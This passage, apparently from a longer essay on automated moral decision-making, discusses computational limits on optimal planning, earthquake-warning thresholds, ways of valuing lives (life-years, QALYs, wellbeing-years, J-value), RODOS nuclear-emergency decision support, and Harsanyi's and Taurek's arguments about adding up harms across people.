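The count also grows quickly if crews can repeat actions. If the flood lasts eight hours and the mayor can choose any of ten actions each hour, she has 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences, and each additional hour multiplies that number by ten. Winfield's simulator tried about 60 movements a second, and at that rate it would need 19 days to go through the 100 million sequences.

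These figures assume that the program already knows what each plan would do, but working out the probabilities is itself hard. Programs often represent them with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another. For example, the chance of a levee failing depends on the river's height, which depends on rainfall. Computing an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even approximating the answer is NP-hard in general.

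Planning a series of actions is harder still when the program can observe only part of the situation, as in a flood with broken gauges. Stenseke cites a proof that no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every such problem if the planning period has no fixed end. If the period does have a fixed end, an algorithm exists but generally takes too long to run. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

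That conclusion is sound, but it depends on the word "perfect". The results describe the worst cases, and Stenseke accepts that small problems stay manageable and that simple networks allow fast answers. Finding the best delivery route is NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan routes every morning because they settle for good ones. Stenseke replies that someone then has to justify how far from the best is acceptable, since an approximation might achieve only half of what was possible. Roff makes a similar point about self-driving cars, whose designers simplify the mathematics to make it computable and so lose any guarantee of the best outcome.

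For the mayor, a plan that saves 80 people and is ready at nine o'clock is better than a perfect plan that is ready after the water arrives. A consequentialist can agree, because delay also has consequences. The complexity results therefore give a consequentialist reason to use rules rather than exact maximisation as a procedure, but they are no objection to judging plans by their consequences.

Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, measured how much a rule can save. They simulated ten situations, each with several possible actions, and gave each action a random value between −40 and +40 that the programs didn't know at first. Three programs then made 300 rounds of decisions:

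- ConsExplore tried every action in a situation, then compared all the recorded values each time and took the best.
- ConsExploit took the first action it found with a positive value.
- ConsExploreDeo searched like ConsExplore, but once it had found the best action it stored a rule for that situation and used the rule from then on.

ConsExplore, ConsExploit and ConsExploreDeo all stabilized after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore, but its results were only satisfactory. ConsExploreDeo reached the same optimal values as ConsExplore with a twentieth of the resources. Stenseke and Balkenius counted the program's steps instead of seconds, so the result doesn't depend on the computer's speed.

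The saving depends on the same ten situations recurring with the same values. House fires recur in a similar way for a fire brigade, but a town may see one great flood in a century. The two programs that looked for the best action also had to try the bad ones first. Stenseke and Balkenius note that this suits only situations in which no action is devastating, so a program could not learn about the diversion gate by opening it. For a crisis, someone has to work out the rule from models beforehand.

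### Rules for the seconds before an earthquake

Earthquake warning is a good case for such rules because there is so little time to decide. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves ahead of the slower, destructive ones, and electronic signals travel faster than both. Sensors near the source can therefore warn a distant building from a few seconds to about a minute before strong shaking arrives. Wu, Beck and Heaton (2012) point out in *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications* that a person who stopped to consider the warning would use up much of that time. They propose an automated framework, ePAD ("earthquake probability-based automated decision-making"), which chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

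They compare it with a simpler rule from earlier work by Grasso, Beck and Manfredi. Let *p* be the probability that the shaking exceeds a dangerous level. Acting needlessly has a cost, *C*_false, and failing to act when the shaking is dangerous forgoes a saving, *C*_save. The system should act if the expected loss from staying idle is larger:

*p* × *C*_save > (1 − *p*) × *C*_false

Rearranging gives a threshold, so that the system acts if

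*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_save + *C*_false)

Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm to a lift's passengers, and stopping before dangerous shaking prevents 19. The lift should then stop whenever the chance of dangerous shaking is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. Engineers can calculate this threshold years in advance, so during the earthquake the controller only has to compare the probability of dangerous shaking with it.

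Wu and colleagues worked through a harder example, an evacuation alarm in an invented four-storey concrete building in Los Angeles. They assumed that a collapse would kill 20 people on average and a partial collapse 2, and that the alarm would prevent 40 per cent of the deaths in a collapse and 80 per cent in a partial collapse. The alarm would therefore save, on average, 8 lives times the probability of collapse, plus 1.6 lives times the probability of partial collapse. They treated interrupting business as equivalent to losing 0.2 lives. On these figures, a rule based only on the chance of collapse should sound the alarm when that chance exceeds about 0.6 per cent.

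Everything in this example happens automatically, but valuing the interruption at 0.2 lives is a moral judgement. If an owner valued it at 2 lives, the alarm would sound only when the expected saving was ten times as large. Wu and colleagues chose evacuation only to test the framework, and they note that in a real earthquake people should drop, cover and hold on instead of trying to leave.

A rule prepared in advance can also account for the time left. *An Engineering Application of Earthquake Early Warning* examines when a building should stop its lifts and open the doors, given that both the warning and the time available are uncertain. Wu (2014), in *Future of Earthquake Early Warning*, adds a model for actions that the shaking would cut short and another for the value of waiting, since the next sensor update may reduce the uncertainty. He also suggests that engineers prepare surrogate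 models, which are quick approximations of slow calculations. The live system puts the latest data into these models, so the result is partly a rule and partly a calculation on the spot.

The approach is harder to extend to larger decisions. If a city can close any combination of 20 bridges, ePAD would have to evaluate more than a million combinations. The existing applications that Wu and colleagues describe have simple procedures and low costs, and include a warning system for Japan's high-speed trains. Delaying a train unnecessarily is a nuisance, but opening the diversion gate unnecessarily would kill ten people, so a threshold's success with lifts is little reason to trust it for the gate.

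### Whether programming in advance changes the ethics

People set a lift's earthquake threshold before anyone knows who will be inside when an earthquake comes. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff discusses, argues that the programmers of self-driving cars have time to make the right choice and so bear more responsibility for bad outcomes than a driver who reacts in an instant. Roff doubts that they face a single choice, because a car makes a long series of uncertain decisions that no engineer can foresee. This objection applies less to a lift or a floodgate, which has only a few possible actions.

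In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) go further than Lin. They argue that it can be permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a person to do in the same situation. They say that programming gives the machine a disposition, and that two things may be true when it is programmed that are no longer true when it acts.

Setting a rule in advance differs from deciding on the spot partly because other people can still respond to the rule. Francis and Karhu imagine a police force whose robots answer any kidnapping with lethal force, killing hostages as well as kidnappers. If everyone knows this, there may be no kidnappings. Announcing the policy could then be right, although ordering the attack during an actual kidnapping would be wrong.

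Another reason to set rules in advance is that nobody yet knows who will be harmed. Suppose three unconscious patients with blood types A, B and AB have a disease that will develop into one of three forms, all equally likely. Each form spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug, which doctors must give to all three or to none, would save those two but kill the patient the disease would have spared. Once the form is known, giving the drug means killing a particular healthy patient to save two, which most people would reject. But programming a medical robot to give the drug before the form is known lowers each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. A utilitarian would give the drug in either case, so this argument is for designers who accept some limits on killing.

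An obvious objection is that the programmer already knows the robot will kill one healthy patient, whatever form the disease takes. If that would be wrong in every possible situation, it seems wrong to arrange it now. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining a separate drug for each patient. Ali's drug would cut his risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and affect nobody else, so a doctor should give it, just as a surgeon should perform a risky operation that halves a patient's chance of dying. The same reasoning applies to the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the shared one. This is a strong answer because anyone who rejects the shared drug has to say which of the three patients should not get their own drug.

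Johann Frick objects that a procedure is permissible only if every stage of it, including those a machine carries out, can be justified to each person at the time. He imagines a device that picks 10 of 100 paralysed children by lottery and kills them in experiments that cure the other 90. Each child might gain on average from the gamble, but Frick holds that starting the device would be wrong. Francis and Karhu reply that only people's acts need justifying, so the question is whether someone may start the device. They change the case so that a button kills 10 children at random and doctors then study the bodies. Pressing the button seems equally wrong, although no later stage harms a child already picked. Frick's test therefore doesn't explain what is wrong with the original device.

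Other cases suggest that a policy isn't justified just because everyone can expect to benefit from it in advance. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill describe ambulances with automatic brakes that don't engage for a pedestrian when stopping would cause more deaths among the patients on board than it would prevent. Everyone in the community might be safer on average, but most people would still object. Francis and Karhu say only that such a gain provides some justification, which doesn't help a designer decide when the justification is sufficient.

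They also discuss what happens if somebody can override the machine. Once the medical robot's operator learns which patient would die, the argument against killing that patient applies again, and it seems the operator should stop the program even though it was right to write it. One of their answers is to limit the claim to machines that nobody can override. This is a serious drawback for a public authority, because the same override protects people from faulty sensors.

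The argument from unknown victims doesn't work in the flood case because the people on the farm know where they live. D takes them from safety to certain death, even if an engineer programs the diversion gate months earlier. The argument would work if all 100 people received their homes by lot after the gate had been set. Before the lottery, each of them would face a 10 per cent risk of death under D and a 36 per cent risk under L, so everyone would have reason to prefer D. The argument suits a national dispatch rule better than the flood case, since almost anyone could end up as any of the patients.

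The law may still reject a rule set in advance. Germany's constitutional court struck down the provision on hijacked planes even though nobody knew, when parliament passed it, who the passengers would be.

The argument from other people's reactions needs adjusting too, because a river can't be deterred, although people can still respond. If the town publishes the height at which the gate opens, the people on the farm can leave when the river approaches that height, and D might then kill nobody. But builders who trust the gate might put more houses in the low district, which would put more people in danger if the gate jammed.

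## Choosing what counts as a better outcome

L is ahead of H and S in the flood case because most calculations so far have counted deaths. The program Jeremy counted days of life instead and recommended S. The calculations use different welfare measures, and neither contains a mistake. The town has to choose a measure before it can determine which plan is best.

### Lives and years of life

The simplest measure of an outcome is the number of lives lost, with every death counted equally. It leaves out injuries, ruined homes, grief and how long people would otherwise have lived. Counting life-years instead accounts for remaining lifespan by adding up the years each person loses.

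| Option | Expected deaths | Expected life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| H | 40 | 40 × 50 = 2,000 |
| S | 50 | 50 × 5 = 250 |
| L | 0.4 × 90 = 36 | 0.4 × 2,250 = 900 |

L is best if the program counts lives, and S is best if it counts life-years, so two officials who agree on every forecast could still send the crews to different places. D kills 10 people who each have 40 years left, a loss of 400 life-years, so S also beats D by that measure. A consequentialist who counts lives has to consider whether to kill the people on the farm, but one who counts life-years would choose S anyway.

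The main objection to counting lives saved is that rescuers only postpone death, and the count treats a delay of one week as equal to a delay of fifty years. It therefore leaves out most of what people want from a rescue.

Counting life-years avoids that objection but gives each care-home resident a tenth of the weight of a district resident, so all 50 together count as much as five people in the district. One defence is that everyone ages, so a rule that favours younger people gives each person priority when young and removes it later, treating people equally over a whole life. The health economist Alan Williams made the related argument that someone who has had a "fair innings" has a weaker claim than someone who hasn't.

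Counting the years of life people stand to lose works for age but not for other things that affect life expectancy. On average, men die earlier than women, and poor people earlier than rich people. A program with accurate life expectancies would send its crew to the richer of two streets even if the residents were all the same age. The designer could prevent this by using one life table for everybody, but the program would then no longer estimate the years these particular people stand to lose.

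There are also positions between the two measures. Let *w* be the weight of a care-home resident relative to a district resident. The expected losses are then

H = 40, S = 50*w*, L = 0.4 × (40 + 50*w*) = 16 + 20*w*

S beats L if 50*w* is less than 16 + 20*w*, which means *w* is below about 0.53. H beats L only if *w* is above 1.2. If the designer counts lives, *w* is 1, and if the designer counts life-years, it is 0.1. Many economists also discount future years, which gives the care home more weight because most of the district's years lie far ahead. At 3.5 per cent a year, the rate used by NICE, England's health-technology assessor, *w* rises to about 0.19. The designer would need a rate of about 16 per cent to reach 0.53.

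In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped valuing the lives of people over 70 at 37 per cent less than those of younger people, after public protests over an air pollution analysis that used this discount. The same discount would set *w* at 0.63, and L would still rank first. Counting life-years discounts the care-home residents far more heavily, but it attracts less attention because life-years look like a neutral unit.

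### Quality weights and the charge of discrimination

A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is one year in full health. Less healthy years count for less, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One way to find the weights is to ask people how many years in full health they would accept in place of ten years with, say, constant pain. If they answer seven, a year with that pain gets a weight of 0.7. Health services use QALYs to compare treatments because the unit covers both longer life and better health. It leaves out other losses, such as losing a home or a job.

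If a year in the care home has a weight of 0.6 and a year in the district 0.9, S loses 150 QALYs, L 780 and H 1,800, the same order as before. The weights matter more when people have equally long to live. Suppose the river threatens two blocks of flats whose residents all have the same life expectancy. One houses 50 wheelchair users with a weight of 0.7, and the other houses 36 people in full health. A year of life for everyone in the first block counts as 35 QALYs, and for everyone in the second as 36, so the program rescues the people in the second block.

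The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy". Disability or illness has already made people's lives harder, and the measure then lowers their chance of rescue for that reason. The weights are also open to doubt, because they often come from surveys of the general public, and many disabled people rate their own lives higher than others expect.

Defenders of QALYs reply that the same weights help disabled people when a health service decides what to fund. If a year in pain counted as much as a year without it, relieving the pain would add nothing to a treatment's score. This is a good reply, but it doesn't apply to the flood. Evacuating a building doesn't treat anyone's disability, so the weights can only reduce the value of rescuing the people who live there. A flood program can count every year of life equally.

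Some analysts of new drugs already count added years equally, whatever the patient's health. This creates a new problem, because a drug that adds ten years and also removes the patient's pain scores no higher than one that adds ten years in pain. The objection to discounting has had some success in US policy, where the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule in 2024 against denying people services based on measures that value extending life less for people with disabilities.

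### Wellbeing-years and the end of a lockdown

A wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. It covers loneliness, unemployment and bereavement as well as health, as long as they affect people's survey answers. If a district resident would have reported 7.5 for each of 50 more years, an early death loses 375 wellbeing-years. An option that left 10,000 people half a point less satisfied for a year would lose 5,000, as much as about 13 such deaths. Because the unit puts disappointment and death on the same scale, it immediately raises the question of whether many small losses, added up across people, should outweigh a few deaths.

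In *When to Release the Lockdown* (April 2020), Richard Layard, Andrew Clark, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues used wellbeing-years to assess when the United Kingdom should end its first Covid-19 lockdown. They counted higher incomes, less unemployment, better mental health, more schooling and greater confidence in the government as gains from an earlier release. The losses were more deaths from the virus and from other conditions if hospitals became overstretched, along with more road deaths, commuting, carbon emissions and air pollution. By their method, a government should end the lockdown when another month of it would lose more wellbeing-years than it saved. Their illustrative figures favoured 1 June over 1 May.

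The calculation combined several harms that the epidemiological models had left out in a single total. But it had to take the number of extra deaths from those same uncertain models, and it estimated the effects of unemployment and lost income from data collected in ordinary times, when people who lost their jobs could still see their friends. Choosing between release dates also leaves out the option of opening schools first and restaurants much later. And some of the economic loss would have continued after any release, since many people stay home during an epidemic even without an order.

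A deeper difficulty is deciding which score is no better than being dead, which an analyst must do to compare death with dissatisfaction. If that score is 0, someone with ten years left at 7.5 loses 75 wellbeing-years by dying. If it is 2, the loss is 55. Every death then counts for about a quarter less, while a point of distress among the living counts as much as before, so the best release date moves earlier. Life-satisfaction surveys don't measure where this score lies, and more data on infections won't settle it. The sum also assumes that a step from 3 to 4 means the same to everyone as a step from 7 to 8, which is uncertain.

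### Money and the J-value

Money has the advantage of covering almost anything, including levees and ruined houses. Economists usually derive the value of preventing a death from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. British officials use roughly that figure for road safety. At £2 million each, preventing the four expected deaths that separate L from H is worth £8 million, so H would become the better option if reinforcing the levee cost over £8 million more than evacuating the care home.

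The strongest objection to valuing safety by what people will pay for it is that rich people will pay more than poor people for the same safety. Governments avoid the worst of this problem by assigning every life the same national value. But they tend to value property at market prices, so a flood program that adds up deaths and damage will still tend to protect a street of villas before a street of cheap flats.

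The J-value is a way to judge safety spending that starts from national income instead of people's stated willingness to pay. It assumes that people's quality of life depends on income *G* and remaining life expectancy *X*:

*Q* = *G*^(1 − ε) × *X*

Here ε measures aversion to risk. A safety measure costs income and adds life expectancy, and society should spend at most the amount that leaves *Q* unchanged. If ε is 0.9, for example, a 1 per cent gain in life expectancy justifies giving up about 10 per cent of income. The J-value is the actual cost divided by this maximum, so a measure with a J-value above 1 costs more than it is worth.

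In 2017, Ian Waddington, Philip Thomas and colleagues applied the method to the permanent and long-term relocations after the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. For Chernobyl, it supported moving people who would otherwise have lost about nine months or more of life expectancy. That covered between 26 and 62 per cent of the roughly 115,000 people moved in 1986, and none of the 220,000 moved after 1990. For Fukushima, it did not support any of the 160,000 long-term relocations. Waddington and colleagues recommended that governments use relocation sparingly, if at all, after a major nuclear accident.

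Their conclusion applies only to long-term moves, not to a short evacuation while a reactor is still releasing radioactive material. It also relies on hindsight, since officials in 1986 had much poorer estimates of the doses. An average loss of life expectancy can hide a large loss for a few people, including children, who are more sensitive to radiation. Because the maximum depends on national income, the same dose could justify moving people in a rich country but not in a poor one.

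The J-value also leaves out much of what relocation does to people. Some effects would count further against moving, because evacuees lose their neighbours and their work, and many old people died after leaving Fukushima's hospitals and care homes. Others would count in favour of moving, such as the fear of living on contaminated land or the difficulty of selling farm produce from it. I don't expect these omissions to cancel out, and a government that used only the J-value could not tell whether they did.

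### Scoring several criteria at once

Wellbeing-years and money fold everything into one unit at rates that come from surveys or markets. Multi-attribute value theory leaves the rates to the people responsible for the decision. They list the criteria that matter to them, score each option on each criterion, and add the scores using weights:

V(*a*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*a*)

V(*a*) is the overall value of option *a*, and *i* stands for a criterion, such as cost, not a person. The score *v*ᵢ(*a*) runs from 0 for the worst level of criterion *i* to 1 for the best, and the weights add up to 1.

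A weight measures how much it matters to improve one criterion from its worst level to its best, compared with doing the same for the other criteria. In the swing method, participants give 100 points to the improvement they value most and fewer points to the rest. Suppose the mayor wants to consider both deaths and life-years. Among H, S and L, expected deaths range from 50 to 36 and life-years lost from 2,000 to 250. If she gives 100 points to the reduction in deaths and 50 to the reduction in life-years lost, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. L then scores 0.88, H 0.48 and S 0.33.

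S overtakes L if the weight on deaths falls below about 0.27. The mayor may find that number hard to interpret, but it can be restated as a trade between deaths and life-years. S leads to 14 more expected deaths than L and saves 650 more life-years, so choosing S means treating the prevention of one death as less important than saving about 46 life-years. Another way to obtain weights is to ask about such trades directly, adjusting two imaginary options until the person finds them equally good.

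The formula is easy to misuse. Deaths and life-years partly measure the same loss, so the mayor should include both only if she thinks a death matters beyond the years it takes. The weights also depend on the list of options. If an engineer added an option with 10 expected deaths, the worst-to-best move would cover 40 deaths instead of 14, and each death would count for only about a third as much unless the mayor reset the weights. Finally, simple addition works only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the others. That isn't true if, for example, money for emergency shelters matters only when many people have to leave home.

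### What officials weighed in RODOS

European researchers built this method into RODOS, a decision-support system for nuclear emergencies. Developing RODOS became a priority for the European Commission's radiation-protection research after Chernobyl. One part of the system predicts where radioactive material will spread, another simulates countermeasures and estimates their effects, and a third, Web-HIPRE, ranks the countermeasures using multi-attribute value theory.

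*Multi-criteria Decision Support and Evaluation of Strategies for Nuclear Remediation Management*, by Geldermann, Bertsch and colleagues, describes a German workshop that tried this kind of decision support on an imaginary reactor accident. The 18 participants, who included officials and politicians from regional, state and federal authorities, compared eight ways to deal with contaminated milk. They first built a value tree, a diagram that divides an overall goal into criteria and then into things that someone can measure or estimate. Its four main branches were radiological effectiveness, resources, impact and acceptance. Impact covered the amount of food above the legal limit, the area affected and the cost. Acceptance covered the public, farmers, and trade and industry.

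The table below compares the two highest-ranked options. RODOS calculated the values in the first four rows, and the participants estimated acceptance on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Move cows to clean feed at once | Dispose of the milk |
|---|---|---|
| Total radiation dose avoided, all people together (person-sieverts) | about 6,200 | 12,000 |
| Food above the limit | 49 million kg | 112 million kg |
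| Area affected | 179 km² | 2,640 km² |
| Workers needed | 658 | 0 |
| Acceptance by public, farmers, trade | 80, 100, 80 | 100, 20, 40 |

The participants gave acceptance the highest weight, followed by impact. Radiological effectiveness came last, with about 11.5 per cent of the total. Moving the cows ranked first, although disposing of the milk would avoid almost twice the dose. The result was fairly stable: the weight on acceptance could fall by about 26 per cent before a third option, processing the milk, took first place. Hiete, Bertsch and colleagues (2010) varied the data and preferences at random in a similar example in *Evaluation strategies for nuclear and radiological emergency and post-accident management*. Moving the cows came first in 77 per cent of cases and disposal in the other 23 per cent.

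The participants ranked health last in a nuclear emergency because the law already bans milk above a certain level of contamination, so the doses in the calculation were very unlikely to reach anyone. This constraint had removed most of the health risk before the scoring began. Copying these weights into a program for a country without such a ban would give a dangerous result.

The weight on acceptance is harder to defend. Acceptance scores predict how people will react to a plan rather than how well they will fare under it. Acceptance does affect outcomes, because farmers who reject a measure may not carry it out. But the participants were guessing at the reactions of people who mostly weren't in the room. A program that gives those guesses the largest weight may rank a popular measure above one that does people more good.

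Most participants who filled in a questionnaire found the workshop useful for training, and many valued the plain-English reports explaining why one option ranked above another. But they were working on a decision that could take days or weeks. Officials in Finland had tried the same approach on the first hours of an accident, with less success.

### Weighing criteria in the first hours

In 1997 the Finnish radiation authority STUK and the Helsinki University of Technology held a series of meetings on iodine tablets, sheltering and evacuation. *RODOS and decision conferencing on early phase protective actions in Finland* (Hämäläinen, Sinkko and colleagues, 1998) reports that three participants in one meeting gave quick, preliminary weights for the same invented accident. Two of the three rankings put the most rigorous strategy first, which would evacuate 845,000 people, including most of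 Helsinki. The third participant's ranking favoured a moderate strategy that would evacuate 5,700. That participant had put half of the total weight on costs, while one of the other two had put none on them.

The rigorous strategy cost about 10 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for each cancer death it prevented, while international guidelines recommended between 0.05 and 1.8 million. The group never discussed whether the two people would really have ordered the evacuation, so their weights may reflect the speed of the exercise more than their values. Still, a system that produced this ranking during a real accident would have recommended evacuating most of a capital city based on numbers that people had come up with in minutes.

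The participants also struggled with the unit for cancer. Children's thyroid cancer is fatal in about 10 per cent of cases and the other cancers in about 50 per cent, so the comparison between strategies depends on whether cases or deaths are counted. *Decision analysis interviews on protective actions in Finland* (Hämäläinen, Sinkko and colleagues, 2000) shows a clear example from a later exercise, in which researchers interviewed six experts individually about another invented accident. In the most severe scenario, giving iodine to about 81,000 people was predicted to prevent 45 cases of cancer and 4.3 deaths, while extending sheltering from about 8,000 people to 81,000 was predicted to prevent 8 cases and 3.9 deaths. Iodine looks almost six times as useful when cases are counted, but about equally useful when deaths are.

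The experts also differed over whether to consider when cancers appear. Thyroid cancers appear fairly soon after an accident, and other cancers often decades later. The three experts who said they had ignored this difference were the same three who gave more weight to the other cancers. In the final rankings, the weights of four of the six experts favoured distributing iodine widely without sheltering, and those of the other two favoured adding wide sheltering. Some options' scores differed only in the third decimal place.

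One expert divided "anxiety" into worry about health and worry about property, then gave each as many points as anxiety would have had alone. This gave anxiety twice the weight of the other psychological criteria. The expert was probably trying to describe the problem more precisely, not to make anxiety more important.

Across the meetings and interviews, participants disagreed about what criteria such as "political cost" or "social disruption" meant, and some doubted that a single number could describe a strategy's psychological effects. Many didn't understand the imaginary lotteries that the researchers used to measure their attitudes to risk. Participants felt uneasy about probabilities and concentrated on the worst case. They also kept returning to the international recommendations on when to act, even when the researchers asked them to set these aside. Some of this would improve with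 training, and according to the 1998 report, the participants had spent only a few hours on the method. But people rarely follow an unfamiliar procedure under time pressure, and they would have no time to learn one in the first hours of a nuclear accident.

The participants were willing to use RODOS as a database and calculator, but not to let it rank urgent actions. Its developers made a similar distinction. Hiete and colleagues explain that decisions in the early phase follow emergency plans and dose thresholds, and they reserve multi-attribute value theory for the recovery phase, when people have time to state and discuss their preferences. In the early phase, the value judgments are therefore built into the thresholds, as they are with the earthquake alarm.

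### JRodos today

The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany has been developing the system for emergency centres since about 1990, according to KIT's *JRODOS* page. A rewritten version, JRodos, replaced the original in 2009, according to KIT's *RESIS JRodos Report* (2017). In June 2026, a KIT contributor published the *JRODOS Multi-Model Atmospheric Dispersion Pipeline for Nuclear Emergency Planning*, a module that estimates which areas would need evacuation across a year's worth of realistic weather.

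A new ranking tool has replaced Web-HIPRE and can show how uncertain inputs affect the order of the options. In *Facilitating the Decision-Making Process After a Nuclear Accident*, van Asselt, Twenhöfel and colleagues tested it with panels in the Netherlands and Slovakia on the clean-up of an imaginary contaminated town. The Dutch panel first gave every criterion the same weight, then tripled the weights on health and social acceptance. Light cleaning that produced little waste ranked first both times. Replacing roofs and removing soil ranked first only when health received half of the total weight. Both panels warned that weighting is very subjective, and van Asselt and colleagues present the ranking as an aid to discussion that can't replace the government's final decision.

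JRodos has a simpler screening tool for early actions, which Raskob, Landman and Trybushnyi (2017) describe in *JRODOS*. The user sets the highest total dose that residents may receive over a given period, and the tool finds a set of actions, such as sheltering, evacuation and food restrictions, that keeps their dose below that limit. This is much faster than building a value tree, and a user who lowers the limit can enlarge the evacuated area without having to say how much disruption preventing a cancer is worth.

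## Adding up gains and losses across people

Measured in wellbeing-years, a year of mild dissatisfaction for 10,000 people outweighs a dozen early deaths. Accepting that result means assuming that we can meaningfully compare one person's dissatisfaction with another's death, and that only the total matters, however unevenly the losses fall. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, question both assumptions. People differ in temperament and in how they report their feelings, so comparing their wellbeing may be impossible with current methods. A sum also gives two situations the same value whenever their totals match, even if one is far more unequal.

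In the flood case, a program can avoid most of the measuring by entering 1 for everyone who lives and 0 for everyone who dies. But whoever chooses these numbers is deciding to treat every survival as equally valuable, since nobody has measured what survival is worth to each of the 90 people.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that methods for putting people on a common scale each build in an assumption. Some health economists ask how many people they would have to help a little to do as much good as helping one person a lot. The answers yield a number for each kind of help only if the good done to a group is the sum of the good done to its members, which is what the utilitarian wanted to establish. Another method counts the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice. On that scale, a sensitive person gains more than others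 from the same improvement, so a program using it would send more help to sensitive people.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Utilitarians long took the adding for granted. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it, known as the aggregation theorem, which starts from three premises:

1. What is good for each person under uncertainty follows expected utility theory. Each possible outcome has a number, and a gamble is worth the expected value of those numbers.
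2. What is good overall follows the same theory.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, given the risks each person faces, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this Ex-Ante Pareto.

The overall ranking must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual numbers. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with people who receive fruit, but it works equally well with a rescue. Suppose Ann and Bob are trapped by the flood. For Ann, surviving with a broken leg is as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of surviving unhurt and a 20 per cent chance of death. If death is 0 and surviving unhurt is 1, surviving with a broken leg is 0.8 for her. Bob's injury would be worse, and surviving with it would be 0.6 for him.

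The overall scale runs from 0 if both die to 1 if both survive unhurt. Let *A* be the overall value of the outcome where Ann survives unhurt and Bob dies, and *B* the value of the reverse.

1. Compare two gambles. In one, a coin decides whether both survive injured or both die. In the other, exactly one survives, injured, and the coin decides which. Ann and Bob each have the same half chance in both gambles, so Ex-Ante Pareto makes the gambles equally good.
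2. If *x* is the overall value of both surviving injured, the first gamble is worth 0.5*x*.
3. Saving Ann injured while Bob dies is worth 0.8*A*, because only Ann's fate varies. Saving Bob injured while Ann dies is worth 0.6*B*. The second gamble is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.8*A* + 0.6*B*).
4. So *x* = 0.8*A* + 0.6*B*, a weighted sum.

If Ann and Bob would be equally well off unhurt and equally badly off dead, impartiality requires *A* and *B* to be equal, so each is 0.5 and *x* is 0.7. Setting *A* and *B* equal requires a comparison of Ann's welfare with Bob's, which the theorem doesn't provide. Harsanyi held that anyone who accepts his premises must act as if they could make such comparisons, even if they lack the facts to do so.

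Some critics reject Ex-Ante Pareto when outcomes are uncertain. The first step shows why, because it compares a gamble that may kill both people with one that is certain to kill one and spare the other. Someone who dislikes inequality may prefer the first gamble because both people share the same fate, while someone who fears losing everyone may prefer the second because it guarantees a survivor. L is like the first gamble, because all 90 people live or die together. A sum gives L the same score as a plan that would certainly save 54 people chosen at random.

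Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but, as Mongin (1994) recounts, objected to Harsanyi using it to argue for utilitarianism. The numbers in the theorem come from gambles, so they may not measure wellbeing itself. Suppose each person's number is the square root of their wellbeing. Two people with 5 units each have a combined score of 4.5, while one with 10 and one with nothing score 3.2, although total wellbeing is the same. The theorem allows this formula, which favours the worse off.

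Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism. That also requires assuming that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as the average wellbeing it offers. It would then be no worse for someone with a moderately good life to accept a coin toss that would either double their wellbeing or reduce it to zero. Few people would agree to that toss, and a designer who would refuse it has a reason, on Harsanyi's own premises, to give extra weight to those who are badly off.

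### A fair chance for the person who loses

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose a rescue boat has room for one more person, and Ann and Bob are alike in every relevant way, so giving the place to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. Under expected utility theory, a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than either, so tossing a coin is no better than handing Ann the place. Diamond thought the toss was clearly better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

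Harsanyi's defenders can answer by describing the outcomes more fully. Bob's death after he loses a fair toss then counts as a different outcome from his death after an official picked Ann without a toss. This preserves the premise, but a program would have to record how it made each choice and assign a weight to unfairness.

The toss also raises a puzzle. Once Ann has won, the official can give her the place or toss again. If tossing was better than giving her the place before, it might seem better now too. The natural reply is that Bob has already had his chance. A program that recalculates from the current situation every few minutes would not account for this unless its designer made it store the result of the toss.

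When two options really tie, choosing between them at random causes no extra deaths. Many sorting routines leave tied items in the order they were entered, so a district at the top of the list would win every tie.

### Whether numbers count

A coin toss is much more controversial when the groups differ in size. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can rescue either one stranger or five should toss a coin. He reasoned that nobody suffers five deaths, because each person loses only their own life, and that the toss gives all six the same 50 per cent chance of survival.

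*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) describes a survey that put a similar case to members of the public. A coastguard can reach either a lifeboat with one person or another with five before a storm overturns both. Of 109 people, 107 chose to save the five and two chose to toss a coin.

Philosophers including Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to explain what is wrong with the coin toss without adding up welfare. If there is one person in each boat, a toss is fair. If a second person is then added to the southern boat and the coastguard still tosses a coin, that person's presence has made no difference to the decision, as though their life did not matter. The second person must therefore break the tie in favour of the southern boat.

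This argument shows less than it appears to. A lottery with odds of two to one also lets the newcomer make a difference, without guaranteeing that the larger group wins. The newcomer also breaks the tie only in combination with the person already in the boat, which looks like the adding that the argument was supposed to avoid.

Each alternative has a drawback. Taurek's coin toss gives each side a 50 per cent chance, even with a million people on one side. A lottery weighted by group size would send the coastguard to the single person one time in six, and the other five would die. Always saving the larger group leaves the person in the other boat no chance, and if the same village always has the smaller group, its people are never rescued.

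### Small losses to many people

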